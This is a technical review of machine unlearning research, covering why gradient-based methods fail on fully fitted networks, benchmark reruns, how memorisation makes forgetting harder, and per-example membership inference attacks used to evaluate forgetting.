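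A model can have no error on the retained data and still encode the data it was supposed to forget. For example, suppose a linear model with three weights predicts $\theta^\top x$. It trains from zero weights on a retained example, $x = (1,0,0)$ with target 2, and on an example to forget, $x = (0,1,0)$ with target 3. Gradient descent on the squared error ends at $\theta_o = (2,3,0)$. This model fits the retained example exactly, but its second weight equals the target it was supposed to forget. Retraining from zero weights on the retained example alone gives $(2,0,0)$.

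Gradient ascent cannot repair this model, because the squared error on the forgotten example is exactly zero and so is its gradient. A larger step size makes no difference. Block and colleagues prove the general version for updates of the form

$$\theta_u = \theta_o - P_r \nabla \mathcal{J}(\theta_o; D_r) + P_f \nabla \mathcal{J}(\theta_o; D_f) + \xi,$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the average loss, $P_r$ and $P_f$ are matrices that scale the gradients, and $\xi$ is random noise. If the original model fits every example exactly, both gradients are zero and the method does nothing except add noise.

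The theorem assumes a loss that reaches its minimum at an exact fit, as squared error does. Cross-entropy approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover ordinary classifiers. It therefore doesn't contradict the proof that a single ascent step works, because the cross-entropy gradient still has a direction however small it gets, while the squared-error gradient vanishes at an exact fit.

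Block and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as the simplest model that fits the retain set:

$$\theta_r^* \in \arg\min_\theta R(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} \mathcal{J}(\theta'; D_r).$$

$R$ measures complexity, for example by the length of the weight vector or the number of active neurons. In the small example, the shortest weight vector that fits the retained data is $(2,0,0)$, the same as the retrained model. For a deep network, the simplest fit and the retrained model may differ, because ordinary training is not guaranteed to find the simplest fit. A method could then satisfy this definition without matching a retrained model.

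To find the simplest model without retraining, Block and colleagues use the gradient of the model's *output* instead of the gradient of its loss. The loss gradient is the product $J^\top(p - e_y)$, and only the error $p - e_y$ vanishes when the model fits. The output gradient is $J$ itself, and it stays informative. They look for a change $\Delta$ to the weights that solves

$$\min_\Delta\; R(\theta_o + \Delta) + \hat{R}(\Delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla f(\theta_o, x_i)^\top \Delta = 0 \;\text{ for every retained } x_i.$$

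The constraint keeps $\Delta$ at right angles to the output gradients of the retained examples, so the predictions on them stay the same to a first approximation. This approximation holds only for small changes, so the extra term $\hat{R}$ limits how far the weights move. In the example, the output gradient for the retained input is $(1,0,0)$, so the first weight must stay at 2 while the other two can change. The shortest weight vector that meets this constraint is $(2,0,0)$.

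Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, use a similar constraint for a different purpose. They start from the gradient on the forget set and remove the parts that would interfere with a batch of retained data. This protects the retained data, but the remaining step can't be larger than the original gradient, so if that gradient is tiny, the step is too.

Block and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the exact solution for linear models and, with the right choice of $\hat{R}$, for networks with several linear layers. For networks with one non-linear hidden layer, they prove only that the result still fits the retain set and has no more active neurons than there are retained examples. They have no guarantee for deep non-linear networks.

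The practical algorithm, MinNorm-OG, works through the retain set in batches. It computes output gradients for a few examples in each batch and shrinks the part of the weights that those outputs don't depend on. It then takes an ordinary training step on the batch to repair any damage. The algorithm doesn't use the forget set, on the assumption that anything not needed for the retained data can be removed.

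Block and colleagues compared it with other methods in three experiments:

- *Data poisoning.* A small network learned a sine curve from data that included false points at a height of 1.5. After 1,000 epochs of unlearning, the largest distance from the true curve was 0.84 for MinNorm-OG and 1.58 for descent on the retain set (medians of 20 trials). For gradient ascent it was 3.56 after 10 epochs, 27.7 after 100 and 1,700 after 1,000.
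- *Label erasure.* Networks learned to name both the content and the colour of handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 images, and then had to behave as if they had only ever seen grey ones. MinNorm-OG gave the best trade-off, but every method lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. Methods based on descent often stayed close to the original model.
- *Representation collapse.* A network learned to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart by shape. Without the forget set, colour alone would have been enough, so successful unlearning should turn the network into a colour classifier. With 1% of the retain set and five epochs, MinNorm-OG reached 100% accuracy on colour, Negative Gradient Plus 90%, SCRUB 80%, and both gradient ascent and a version of descent with added noise 50%.

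In the sine experiment, descent struggled to leave the original solution, which is consistent with the theory, while ascent became unstable once it started to move. But even the best method was 0.84 away from a curve with a height of 1. In the colour experiment, Negative Gradient Plus and SCRUB also reached 100% after ten epochs. The theorem covers a single update at an exact fit, and repeated updates with ordinary losses can evidently move the model away from that fit.

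All three experiments use forget sets whose removal changes the best solution completely. Most deletion requests concern scattered photographs that make little difference to the classifier, and a strong preference for simpler models may be less useful for those requests. This preference could also remove things the model legitimately learned from the retain set, since the algorithm protects only a few examples at a time.

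### The length of training

Thudi and colleagues give a separate reason why thorough training could make unlearning harder. It concerns the way each training step depends on the ones before it. Let $w_0$ be the weights at the start and $\eta$ the step size. After two steps, on batches 0 and 1, the weights are approximately

$$w_2 \approx w_0 - \eta\,(g_0 + g_1) + \eta^2 H_1 g_0,$$

where $g_0$ and $g_1$ are the gradients of the two batches at the starting weights and $H_1$ is the matrix of second derivatives for batch 1. To forget batch 0, the Unrolling method adds $\eta g_0$ back. The term $\eta^2 H_1 g_0$ stays behind. It exists because batch 0 moved the weights, and the gradient of batch 1 was different at the new position.

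Over a full training run, every step influences all the later ones in this way. Thudi and colleagues calculate that removing even the largest of these terms would, with one example per batch, cost at least as much as training again. They estimate the size of what remains and call it the *unlearning error*:

$$e = \eta^2 \, \frac{\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert}{t} \, \sigma \, \frac{t(t-1)}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2 \sigma\,(t-1)\,\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert.$$

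Here $t$ is the number of steps and $\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert$ is the distance between the first and last weights. In the derivation, $\sigma$ is the largest singular value (the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector) of any second-derivative matrix along the way, so the formula is an upper bound on the leading terms. That bound is loose, so in practice $\sigma$ is the average of the largest singular values at different steps, which makes the formula an estimate. Doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the error if the distance and $\sigma$ stay the same.

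The estimate relies on rough approximations. It assumes that the weights change at a constant rate, although in a fitted model they change more slowly near the end of training. It also drops all terms with higher powers of $\eta$, and the number of these terms grows quickly with the length of training. The evidence for the estimate is mainly empirical. Across 160 training set-ups, its correlation with the actual distance between unlearned and retrained weights was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100, measured with the limited reference models described earlier.

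A small distance between weights does not prove forgetting, however. When Thudi and colleagues applied Amnesiac unlearning to 27 sets of models, they found no consistent relation between this distance and a score for membership inference risk. The correlation was −0.29 on one dataset and −0.02 on the other.

They looked for ways to lower the unlearning error by changing the original training. Training for fewer steps worked but cost accuracy. A standard penalty on large weights gave no consistent benefit and often made the error worse, because small final weights are not necessarily close to the initial ones. Their own proposal adds a penalty on the spread of the logits:

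$$\mathcal{L}_{SD} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \gamma \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (z_k - \bar{z})^2},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\bar{z}$ is the average logit and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Cross-entropy alone keeps pushing the correct logit away from the others. The penalty stops this early, so the weights end up closer to where they began.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, setting $\gamma = 5$ lowered the unlearning error from 132 to 98 and accuracy from 77.1% to 73.2%. At $\gamma = 20$, the error fell to 11.5, but accuracy fell to 34.7%. The film-review model did much better, with one setting that reduced its unlearning error from 85.1 to 8.9 and left accuracy at 92.1%. The developer has to choose this loss before training, so it cannot help with a model that has already been trained.

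Thudi and colleagues designed the penalty to shorten the distance travelled, but it also keeps the cross-entropy gradient from vanishing. With two classes, the combined loss on a single example is lowest when the wrong class has a probability of $\gamma/2$. Setting $\gamma = 0.1$ therefore holds the model's confidence at 95%, so the cross-entropy gradient can't fall to zero. Part of any improvement from the penalty might come from preventing a full fit.

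The two arguments nevertheless concern different properties of a model. Gradients vanish when the final model fits its training data, while the unlearning error accumulates over the training steps. A network can have tiny gradients after little training if it quickly memorises a hundred images, or large gradients after weeks of training if the dataset is too large for it to fit. A bigger step size can compensate for a small gradient, but it cannot recover the effects that a deleted example had on thousands of later steps.

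Li and colleagues include the Unrolling method among those affected by vanishing gradients, but whether it is affected depends on which weights are used to compute the gradient. In theory, the method uses the initial weights. An untrained ten-class network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so the error vector has a length of about 0.95, and later training cannot shrink it. If the method fails there, the length of training is the likelier cause. In their own test, however, Thudi and colleagues computed the gradient at the final weights, where a close fit shrinks it. The version in *MUBox* uses "initial weights" and includes five epochs of fine-tuning. Vanishing gradients can explain its poor results only if those are the original model's weights at the start of fine-tuning, rather than the weights from before the original training.

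## What happened when existing methods were rerun on fully fitted networks?

Li and colleagues ran 23 unlearning methods, including winners of unlearning competitions, on six forgetting tasks and scored them on 11 measures of forgetting, remaining accuracy and efficiency. The tasks included forgetting random samples, forgetting classes and removing poisoned data. Even the strongest methods did well on some tasks and badly on others, and success against poisoning depended heavily on the type of attack.

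The researchers' evidence about thorough training comes mainly from Unrolling, First-order and Second-order, the three gradient-based methods whose failure they tried to explain. They tested these methods on their two fully fitted networks, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a MobileViT (a small network that combines convolutions with transformer attention) trained on 50 classes of TinyImageNet.

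### Forgetting scattered images

In random-sample forgetting, the three methods achieved almost nothing. The table gives their forget-accuracy gaps in percentage points.

| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet, MobileViT |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing baseline | about +9.9 | about +44.4 |
| Unrolling | +9.9 | +44.4 |
| First-order | +9.7 | +44.4 |
| Second-order | +9.9 | +44.4 |

The original networks had 100% accuracy on the forget set, so the retrained models must have scored about 90% on it for CIFAR-10 and 56% for TinyImageNet. Retraining would make the network misclassify about 99 of every thousand forgotten CIFAR-10 images, while the First-order update made it misclassify about two.

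The figures are larger for TinyImageNet because training on the forget set had raised that network's accuracy on those images by about 44 points, compared with only about 10 for the CIFAR-10 network. An unlearned model cannot score above 100% on the forget set, so doing nothing already gives the largest possible gap. Practically all of that gap remained on both datasets, so the methods did not perform worse on TinyImageNet.

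Cadet and colleagues repeated each of their tests from ten random starting points, but Li and colleagues give single figures with no measure of spread, so the difference between +9.7 and +9.9 could be noise. The overall failure is much too large to be noise, since a successful method would have a gap near zero.

### Forgetting a whole class

The methods gave different results on the same original networks when the task was to forget a class. The First-order update nearly succeeded on both datasets. On TinyImageNet, it closed about 97 points of the 100-point gap between the original and retrained models' accuracy on that class. Unrolling succeeded on CIFAR-10. The Second-order update again changed little.

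These results are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the hypothesis, in the paper's appendix, that a well-trained network's gradients are too close to zero to guide unlearning. The First-order update computes its gradients on the original model, so it should have failed at both tasks if those gradients were useless.

A weaker reading survives, in which the gradients are small but add up when the images have something in common. When nothing replaces the deleted data, the First-order update is a single step of gradient ascent:

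$$\theta_u = \theta_o + \tau \sum_{z \in D_f} \nabla \ell(z, \theta_o),$$

where $\tau$ is a constant called the unlearning rate. Suppose that every image in the forget set has a gradient of length $g$. If 500 such gradients point the same way, their sum has length $500g$. If they point in unrelated directions, most of it cancels and the sum has a length of only about $22g$, because it grows with the square root of the number of images. For 5,000 images, the number in a CIFAR-10 class, the lengths are $5{,}000g$ and about $71g$. Real gradients fall somewhere in between, but those from a single class should be much better aligned than those from a random sample.

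Convergence sharpens the contrast between forgetting a random sample and forgetting a class. Training stops changing the weights when the gradients of all the training images nearly cancel. A random sample resembles the full training set, so its gradients nearly cancel too. The gradients of a single class need not, because its images all push the score for that class up while images of other classes push it down. Gradients can cancel without being individually small, so a single-step method could fail to forget a random sample even on a converged model that still makes many errors on its training data.

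Forgetting a class is also a cruder task than forgetting scattered images. If a ten-class network gives an image's correct class a probability of 0.9999 and divides the rest equally among the other nine, the correct logit is about 11.4 higher than the others. Subtracting 12 from that class's logit for every input would make the network misclassify the image and every other image of the class that it recognises no more confidently, while hardly affecting images of other classes. No such shortcut exists for scattered images, because the network still has to recognise the other images of each class.

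A method that succeeds at class forgetting may therefore still be unable to remove the influence of particular images. Its success does show that the gradients of a fully fitted network can still change the network's behaviour a great deal.

SCRUB, the teacher–student method, failed at class forgetting on TinyImageNet, where the First-order update nearly succeeded. The hypothesis was about the three gradient-based methods and does not predict that one of them would beat SCRUB on a fully fitted network. SCRUB may have stalled at its first step, where it has no error to work with on the forget set, or its settings may have been unsuitable.

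### Settings that may not carry over

Li and colleagues took most of their hyperparameters (the settings chosen before running a method) from the original papers. This applies the same rule to every method, but it favours methods whose settings happen to suit the new networks.

Unrolling is especially exposed to this problem because its update depends on the original training recipe. To delete one example $x^*$, Thudi and colleagues add

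$$\frac{\eta m}{b}\, \nabla \ell(x^*, w_0)$$

to the final weights, where $\eta$ is the step size, $m$ the number of epochs and $b$ the batch size. The factor $m$ is there because the example contributed one gradient per epoch. The *MUBox* recipe brings back the step-size schedule, momentum and augmentation that the formula leaves out:

- The step size decreased throughout training, so no single value of $\eta$ is right. The starting value would make the correction too large, while the final value could make it almost vanish.
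- With momentum at the common setting of 0.9, a gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it would in plain gradient descent, so the formula removes only a tenth of that movement.
- With augmentation, the network trained on shifted and mirrored versions of the image, whose gradients differ from that of the stored image.

Any of these could make Unrolling fail even if the gradients were large. Unrolling's success at class forgetting on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to the five epochs of fine-tuning in the *MUBox* version, if those epochs use only the retain set.

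The First-order update has a different weakness. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* warns that the developer must calibrate the unlearning rate using some measure of successful forgetting. For the telephone number planted in *Alice in Wonderland*, that measure was exposure. For a correctly labelled photograph, the only obvious measure is a comparison with a retrained model, which the developer is trying to avoid training.

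Li and colleagues used published settings, with exceptions that included First-order's unlearning rates and some numbers of fine-tuning epochs. First-order was also the only one of the three methods to come close at class forgetting on both datasets. This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the rate mattered more than the size of the gradients. A rate that suits a class, whose gradients add up, would also be far too low for a random sample of the same size, because the sample's gradients mostly cancel.

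The First-order and Second-order updates can either delete an image outright or replace it with an altered copy, such as one with some features set to zero. Only replacement produces a gradient that may stay large on a fitted model, so two implementations of the same method could behave very differently on the same network.

The Second-order update has no unlearning rate to adjust, because the curvature of the loss sets the step size. Its derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, one that curves upwards in every direction, which deep networks do not have. Even for convex models, the guarantee in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* weakens as the request grows. It bounds the gradient that remains after the update, which would be zero for a perfectly retrained model. When the developer changes the features of some examples, the bound for the First-order update is proportional to the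 number of examples. The bound for the Second-order update is proportional to the square of that number, so changing ten times as many examples loosens it by a factor of 100.

In the original CIFAR-10 experiment, both updates also worked less well on large requests. They nearly restored the network's normal accuracy after an attacker had swapped 2,500 labels, but neither could repair 10,000. The experimenters applied the updates in batches of 512 images and changed only the network's last, fully connected layers. Accuracy after the repair stayed about the same in larger networks, with up to 42 million weights. A ResNet-18 has only about 11 million, so its size probably doesn't explain the failures in *MUBox*. The number of images to forget is a more plausible reason, but not a complete one, because the First-order update nearly succeeded on a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images.

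### A difference in measures

How the experimenters measured forgetting may explain part of the conflict with the original results. Forget accuracy changes only when the network's top answer changes. An update that lowers the probability of an image's correct class from 0.9999 to 0.90 makes the network much less confident but leaves forget accuracy unchanged.

Thudi and colleagues evaluated unlearning by the distance between weights and by a privacy risk score, which estimates how likely it is that an example was in the training data. They did not use forget accuracy. In networks trained with the ordinary loss, Unrolling roughly halved the privacy risk score for the deleted example, but a method could do that and still leave the forget-accuracy gap at +9.9. Their task was also much smaller, since they removed a single batch rather than a large forget set.

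This means the results from the original tests and *MUBox* could both be correct about the same method, and Li and colleagues conclude that no single measure captures how well a method unlearns. The three methods still fail to match a retrained model, which would misclassify many of the forgotten images.

### The missing comparison

The hypothesis is that these methods work on lightly trained networks but fail on well-trained ones. Testing this requires running them on both, with everything else held constant. *MUBox* has no lightly trained control. The obvious control would be the same ResNet-18 saved early in its 200 epochs, with a retrained model saved at the same point. The hypothesis would gain support if the methods worked on the early network and failed on the final one. If they failed on both, the cause would have to be something else, such as the settings or the task.

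Comparing the two datasets can't replace this control, because the hypothesis is about how well a network fits its training data, and both networks fit theirs perfectly. The two experiments differ in the images, the architecture, the number of classes and the size of the forget set. If a method succeeds on CIFAR-10 and fails on TinyImageNet, any of these differences could be responsible.

A comparison with the original papers can't settle the question either, because those papers differ from *MUBox* in their networks, their measures and, for the First-order and Second-order updates, the kind of change they tried to make to the model. Measuring the gradients directly would be an easier check. Li and colleagues could have reported the average gradient on the forget set for an early and a late version of each network, and how far each method moved the weights.

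### Is the TinyImageNet network well trained?

The network is well trained in the sense that it fits its training data, and it has probably converged. Its test accuracy is 59.88%, far above the 2% expected from random guessing among 50 classes but about 40 points below its training accuracy.

That gap is wider than the one for Thudi and colleagues' ResNet-18, which is one of the networks Li and colleagues criticise. The two networks are difficult to compare because the TinyImageNet task is harder, but a company that needed reliable predictions would have reason to reject either.

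The large gap also changes what the unlearning test measures, because a network that has memorised many individual images has much more to forget than one that has mostly learned general features. The failure on TinyImageNet therefore shows that the three methods, with these settings, cannot undo heavy memorisation. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence about well-trained networks that also recognise new images. The do-nothing gap is smaller there, but the methods closed almost none of it.

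Li and colleagues released the paper as a preprint on 13 May 2025. In February 2026 it was still in its first version, with no journal publication listed, and no other group appears to have repeated its tests of the three methods. The failure at random-sample forgetting is clear enough to take seriously even from one study, but the explanation for it remains untested.

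## Can a lightly trained model hide a failure to forget?

A test can expose a failure to forget only if the original and retrained models behave differently on the forget set. If they already behave alike, the do-nothing baseline passes, and so does any method that barely changes the model. Li and colleagues suggest that unlearning methods worked on weakly trained networks because the gradients were still large. The methods may also have passed while barely changing these networks, because the original models already behaved much like the retrained ones.

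Leaving the original model unchanged is sometimes correct. If it gives every output with exactly the same probability as the retrained model, its outputs contain no trace of the forget set. But if the two models match only on the measure used, the test can miss such traces. Forget accuracy, for example, ignores differences in confidence.

### How much room a test has

The simplest membership inference attack looks only at whether the model's answer is right. It guesses "member" (in the training data) if the model classifies an example correctly, and "non-member" if it doesn't. Suppose a tester runs it on equal numbers of training examples and unseen examples, and the model's accuracies on them are $a_{\text{train}}$ and $a_{\text{test}}$. The attack is right about a share $a_{\text{train}}$ of the members and a share $1 - a_{\text{test}}$ of the non-members, so its overall accuracy is

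$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{train}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - a_{\text{test}}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}}}{2}.$$

The attack's advantage over guessing is half the generalisation gap. If a model successfully unlearned a random sample, the attack's accuracy would fall to about 50%, because a retrained model treats the forgotten images like any other unseen images. The largest signal of failure this test can give is therefore the difference between 50% and the attack's accuracy on the original model.

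| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy if nothing is unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly trained | 79.3% | 73.7% | 52.8% |
| Fully fitted | 100% | 80.7% | 59.7% |
| *MUBox*, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 93.24% | 53.4% |
| *MUBox*, TinyImageNet | 100% | 59.88% | 70.1% |

The first two rows come from a single study, described in the next section. If a method leaves the lightly trained model unchanged, the attack beats chance by only 2.8 points. A tester would need about 460 forgotten and 460 unseen images for that difference to reach two standard errors, roughly the point where luck becomes an unlikely explanation. For the fully fitted model, about 17 of each would be enough.

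A failure to forget is easier to detect when a model fits its training data closely, and harder when it generalises well. By ordinary standards the CIFAR-10 network in *MUBox* is the best trained of the four, yet it leaves this attack hardly more room to detect a failure than the lightly trained model does. The TinyImageNet network leaves the most room because it generalises worst. Asking for "well-trained" test models can therefore make detection easier or harder. Training until the network fits every image makes a failure easier to see, while augmentation and extra data raise test accuracy and make it harder to see.

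### What a random forget set leaves out

The same formula can also be interpreted in terms of memorisation. The memorisation score compares two probabilities, whose averages over the whole training set are the training accuracy and, roughly, the test accuracy. The mean score is therefore close to the generalisation gap, which is about 0.07 for the CIFAR-10 network in *MUBox*.

A mean of 0.07 could come from every image scoring 0.07, or from 7% of the images scoring one and the rest zero. Real networks seem closer to the second case. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) reports that the vast majority of examples have low scores. It also cites Feldman's theoretical result that when the data include many rare kinds of example, a classifier has to memorise some of them to come close to the best possible accuracy. A network with high test accuracy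 can therefore still have memorised some images. These images are a small minority, so a random forget set contains few of them.

A lightly trained network has not yet learned to call a mislabelled cat a chair, so it fails to give the label "chair" whether or not the photo was in its training data. The photo's memorisation score is near zero, and an unlearning method has almost nothing to undo. A test on a lightly trained network therefore omits the examples that would be hardest to unlearn.

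Wichert and Sikdar (2024) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning* that with a random forget set, the unlearned model almost always resembles the original. A tester can't tell whether the method unlearned anything or simply copied the original weights. When they instead chose forget sets of training examples with a large influence on the model, the unlearned models deviated significantly from the retrained ones. Larger forget sets had the same effect, which is plausible even if the kind of example stays the same, because retraining on much less data also changes the reference model. They add that the choice of dataset can also mislead testers.

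*When unlearning is free* (2025) uses the same observation to save computation. It estimates how much each example influences the model's predictions, either on test data or on the example itself, and drops the low-influence examples from the forget set before unlearning starts. In its experiments, dropping them did not weaken privacy, and the influence estimates were better at choosing what to drop than a simple measure of similarity between examples. If that holds generally, much of the unlearning in a benchmark with random forget sets involves images that a developer could leave alone. But the privacy finding depends on the strength of the attacks used to check it, and weak attacks are common in this field.

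### Unlearning what a network has memorised

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of memorisation directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for 30 epochs. The network fitted its training data perfectly but scored about 84% on test images, well short of the usual 93%. They then ranked the training images by memorisation score and made three forget sets from the 3,000 images with the lowest scores, the 3,000 with scores nearest 0.5 and the 3,000 with the highest scores.

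The original network classified all three sets perfectly. Retrained models scored 99.7% on the least memorised images, 73.6% on the middle set and 23.4% on the most memorised. Someone who knew only whether a model had classified one of these images correctly would correctly guess whether it was the original or a retrained model 50.1%, 63.2% and 88.3% of the time, respectively. The three cases used the same original network and the same size of forget set, and differed only in the choice of images.

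To compare methods, Zhao and colleagues multiplied three terms:

$$\text{score} = (1 - d_f)(1 - d_r)(1 - d_t).$$

Here $d_f$, $d_r$ and $d_t$ are the absolute differences between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracies on the forget, retain and test sets. A score of 1 means that the two models' accuracies match on all three sets. The table gives these scores for CIFAR-10, along with the forget-accuracy gaps for the two extreme sets. SalUn (Saliency Unlearning) is a version of random relabelling that changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set. Sparse fine-tuning is Jia and colleagues' method, which penalises the size of the weights.

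| Method | Gap, least memorised | Gap, most memorised | Score, least memorised | Score, middle set | Score, most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +0.3 | +76.6 | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 |
| Gradient ascent | −0.5 | +61.7 | 0.938 | 0.738 | 0.325 |
| Influence-function update | +0.3 | +51.1 | 0.986 | 0.738 | 0.381 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | −1.0 | +32.2 | 0.914 | 0.816 | 0.629 |
| Negative Gradient Plus | −1.4 | +25.0 | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 |
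| Fine-tuning | −0.6 | +22.4 | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| SCRUB | +0.2 | +20.7 | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 |
| Random relabelling | −13.0 | −0.7 | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 |
| SalUn | −18.4 | +8.9 | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 |

No method beat doing nothing on the least memorised images. On the most memorised ones, gradient ascent and the influence-function update were not much better than doing nothing, and both left test accuracy at least eight points lower than retraining did. The differences among the best methods are less certain, because Zhao and colleagues ran each method only three times (six for the relabelling methods) and the results varied a good deal.

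The two relabelling methods showed the opposite pattern. They matched the retrained model best on the most memorised images and worst on the least memorised. Training on wrong labels damages the network's predictions even where there is nothing to forget. After unlearning with SalUn, a common membership attack labelled 96% of the least memorised images "unseen", compared with 1% for the retrained model.

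This pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100, where Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 150 epochs with augmentation. On the most memorised images, SalUn scored only 0.538 and random relabelling 0.409, while Negative Gradient Plus scored highest, at 0.889. Gradient ascent (0.270) and influence-function updates (0.154) were weak again. Doing nothing scored 0.983 on the least memorised images and 0.026 on the most memorised.

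Easy forget sets also distort how researchers tune a method. Zhao and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise its score, and when doing nothing already scores well, the best settings may be the ones that change nothing. Something like this seems to have happened in one of their TinyImageNet experiments, where the forget set was the 3,000 images whose representations inside the network lay furthest from the average. Retrained models classified 92.2% of these images correctly. The original network classified all of them correctly, and it still did after fine-tuning, sparse fine-tuning, Negative Gradient Plus or SalUn. Those four methods scored between 0.919 and 0.921, and doing nothing scored 0.920. On the hardest forget set for the same network, doing nothing scored 0.377 and the six methods scored between 0.442 and 0.866.

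Zhao and colleagues attribute the difficulty of that last set to entanglement, meaning the network represents the forgotten and retained images in similar ways. They treat this as separate from memorisation. But in the corresponding CIFAR-10 experiment, the mean memorisation score was 0.39 in the most entangled set and 0.08 in the least entangled, so memorisation probably accounts for part of the effect.

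Real deletion requests will usually mix ordinary and memorised images. Zhao and colleagues tested a forget set of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 1,000 each at low, medium and high levels of memorisation. They got the best result by leaving the least memorised images alone, fine-tuning to remove the middle group and then applying SalUn to the most memorised. This scored 0.965, while the best single method applied to all 3,000 images scored 0.849. Computing memorisation scores takes far more computation than retraining, but averaging the network's confidence in each image's label over the epochs of training takes little and sorted the images almost as well.

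### Attacks that examine one image at a time

A stronger attack can also expose failures that accuracy misses. The membership attacks common in the unlearning literature are *population attacks*, which apply a single rule to every image. Suppose, with invented figures, that networks give the correct label of an ordinary cat photo a probability of 0.98 even if they have never seen the photo. For an odd cat photo, they give 0.20 if they have never seen it and 0.60 if they trained on it and then unlearned it. A rule that counts every image above 0.90 as a member would flag the ordinary photo even if it was never in the training data, and would miss the odd photo that was. An attacker who knows that networks usually give the odd photo 0.20 when they haven't seen it would find 0.60 suspicious.

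Hayes and colleagues built a *per-example attack* on this principle, called U-LiRA. For each image, they collected networks that had trained on it and then unlearned it, and networks that had never trained on it. They converted each network's probability $p$ for the correct label to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out values close to 0 and 1, and fitted a bell curve to each group. If a new network gives the value $o$, the estimated probability that it once trained on the image is

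$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_u, \sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_u, \sigma_u^2) + \mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_n, \sigma_n^2)},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance, $u$ marks the networks that unlearned the image and $n$ marks those that never saw it. The attack answers "member" if the result is above one half.

For each method, Hayes and colleagues split 10,240 unlearned models in half. They used one half to fit the curves, with 128 models per curve, and attacked the other half. Each forget set contained 200 images from a single CIFAR-10 class.

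Both attacks were over 78% accurate before unlearning. After SCRUB or sparse fine-tuning, the population attack fell below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. If the population attack were exactly 55% accurate, for example, U-LiRA would be between 60% and 65%. Both methods therefore removed some of the evidence of training, but much less than one would conclude from the population attack alone. The two attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so an attack that needs little compute may still be good enough for deciding which of two methods is better.

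Averages also hide differences between individual images. With every method, some images in the forget set became *easier* to identify as training data after unlearning. Negative Gradient Plus also raised this risk for nearly 70% of the retained images that Hayes and colleagues examined, perhaps because further training on the retain set makes the network overfit to it. SCRUB stops when average accuracy on the forget set is close to accuracy on comparable unseen images, but individual images reach the right point at different times, so it stops too late for some and too early for others.

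The networks in this experiment averaged only 73% accuracy on test images, which limits what the figures mean. Poor generalisation makes every membership attack easier, so attacks on a network with 93% test accuracy would probably have started well below 78%. But the attacks also used something besides whether the network's answers were correct, presumably differences in confidence. At a test accuracy of 73%, the simple formula gives only 63.5% for an attack based on correct answers alone, even if the networks fitted their training data perfectly. Accuracy on the chosen class would have to be below 44% for that attack to reach 78%.

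This objection applies less to the comparison between the two attacks, because both were tested on the same networks. U-LiRA gains its advantage from differences between images, which should persist in a network that generalises well, where a few memorised images stand out from many ordinary ones. But the factor of two to three may not hold for networks trained with the full recipe, and testing this would require repeating the experiment on them.

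A second experiment by Hayes and colleagues suggests that the problem extends beyond weak image classifiers. They fine-tuned Google's large language model PaLM 2 for 15 epochs on 1,000 ordinary questions and answers and 300 planted ones, which contained random strings, invented private facts or false statements. The fine-tuned model could reproduce every planted answer. They then tried to unlearn each type with up to ten epochs of gradient ascent or of fine-tuning on the remaining data. U-LiRA stayed at roughly 80% or above for the private facts and false statements. For random strings it dropped sharply after two epochs and then rose again, because the model had begun to give those strings an unusually low probability, which made them just as easy to identify. Planted text that a model can recite is an extreme case of memorisation, so these figures are weak evidence about the ordinary contents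 of a training set.

U-LiRA can also miss a failure to forget, because it assumes that the values for each image follow a bell curve, and unlearning can change the shape of their distribution. For one CIFAR-10 image, the attack was right 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing. When Hayes and colleagues replaced the bell curves with more flexible curves, accuracy on the same image rose to 55.6%.

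## Does more training always make unlearning harder?

More training does not always make unlearning harder. In several experiments that varied the original model's training but not the unlearning method, some methods removed more from fully fitted networks than from lightly trained ones. The results depend on which aspect of training researchers varied and how they measured success.

### A lightly trained and a fully fitted network

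*Grokking* is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. In *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and saved an early version at the usual stopping point and a late version around step 500,000, or roughly 1,280 epochs at their batch size. They applied the same unlearning methods to both versions, with the same settings. In the test shown here, the forget set was 15% of the images in two of the ten classes, or 1,500 images. "Ascent with descent" alternates gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

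| Method | Test accuracy, early / late | Retain accuracy, early / late | Forget accuracy, early / late |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 73.7% / 80.7% | 79.3% / 100% | 86.3% / 100% |
| SCRUB | 73.1% / 81.9% | 78.5% / 89.7% | 85.4% / 79.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 69.7% / 80.4% | 75.2% / 81.0% | 75.6% / 70.9% |
| Ascent with descent | 68.9% / 76.0% | 61.9% / 84.3% | 57.3% / 47.1% |
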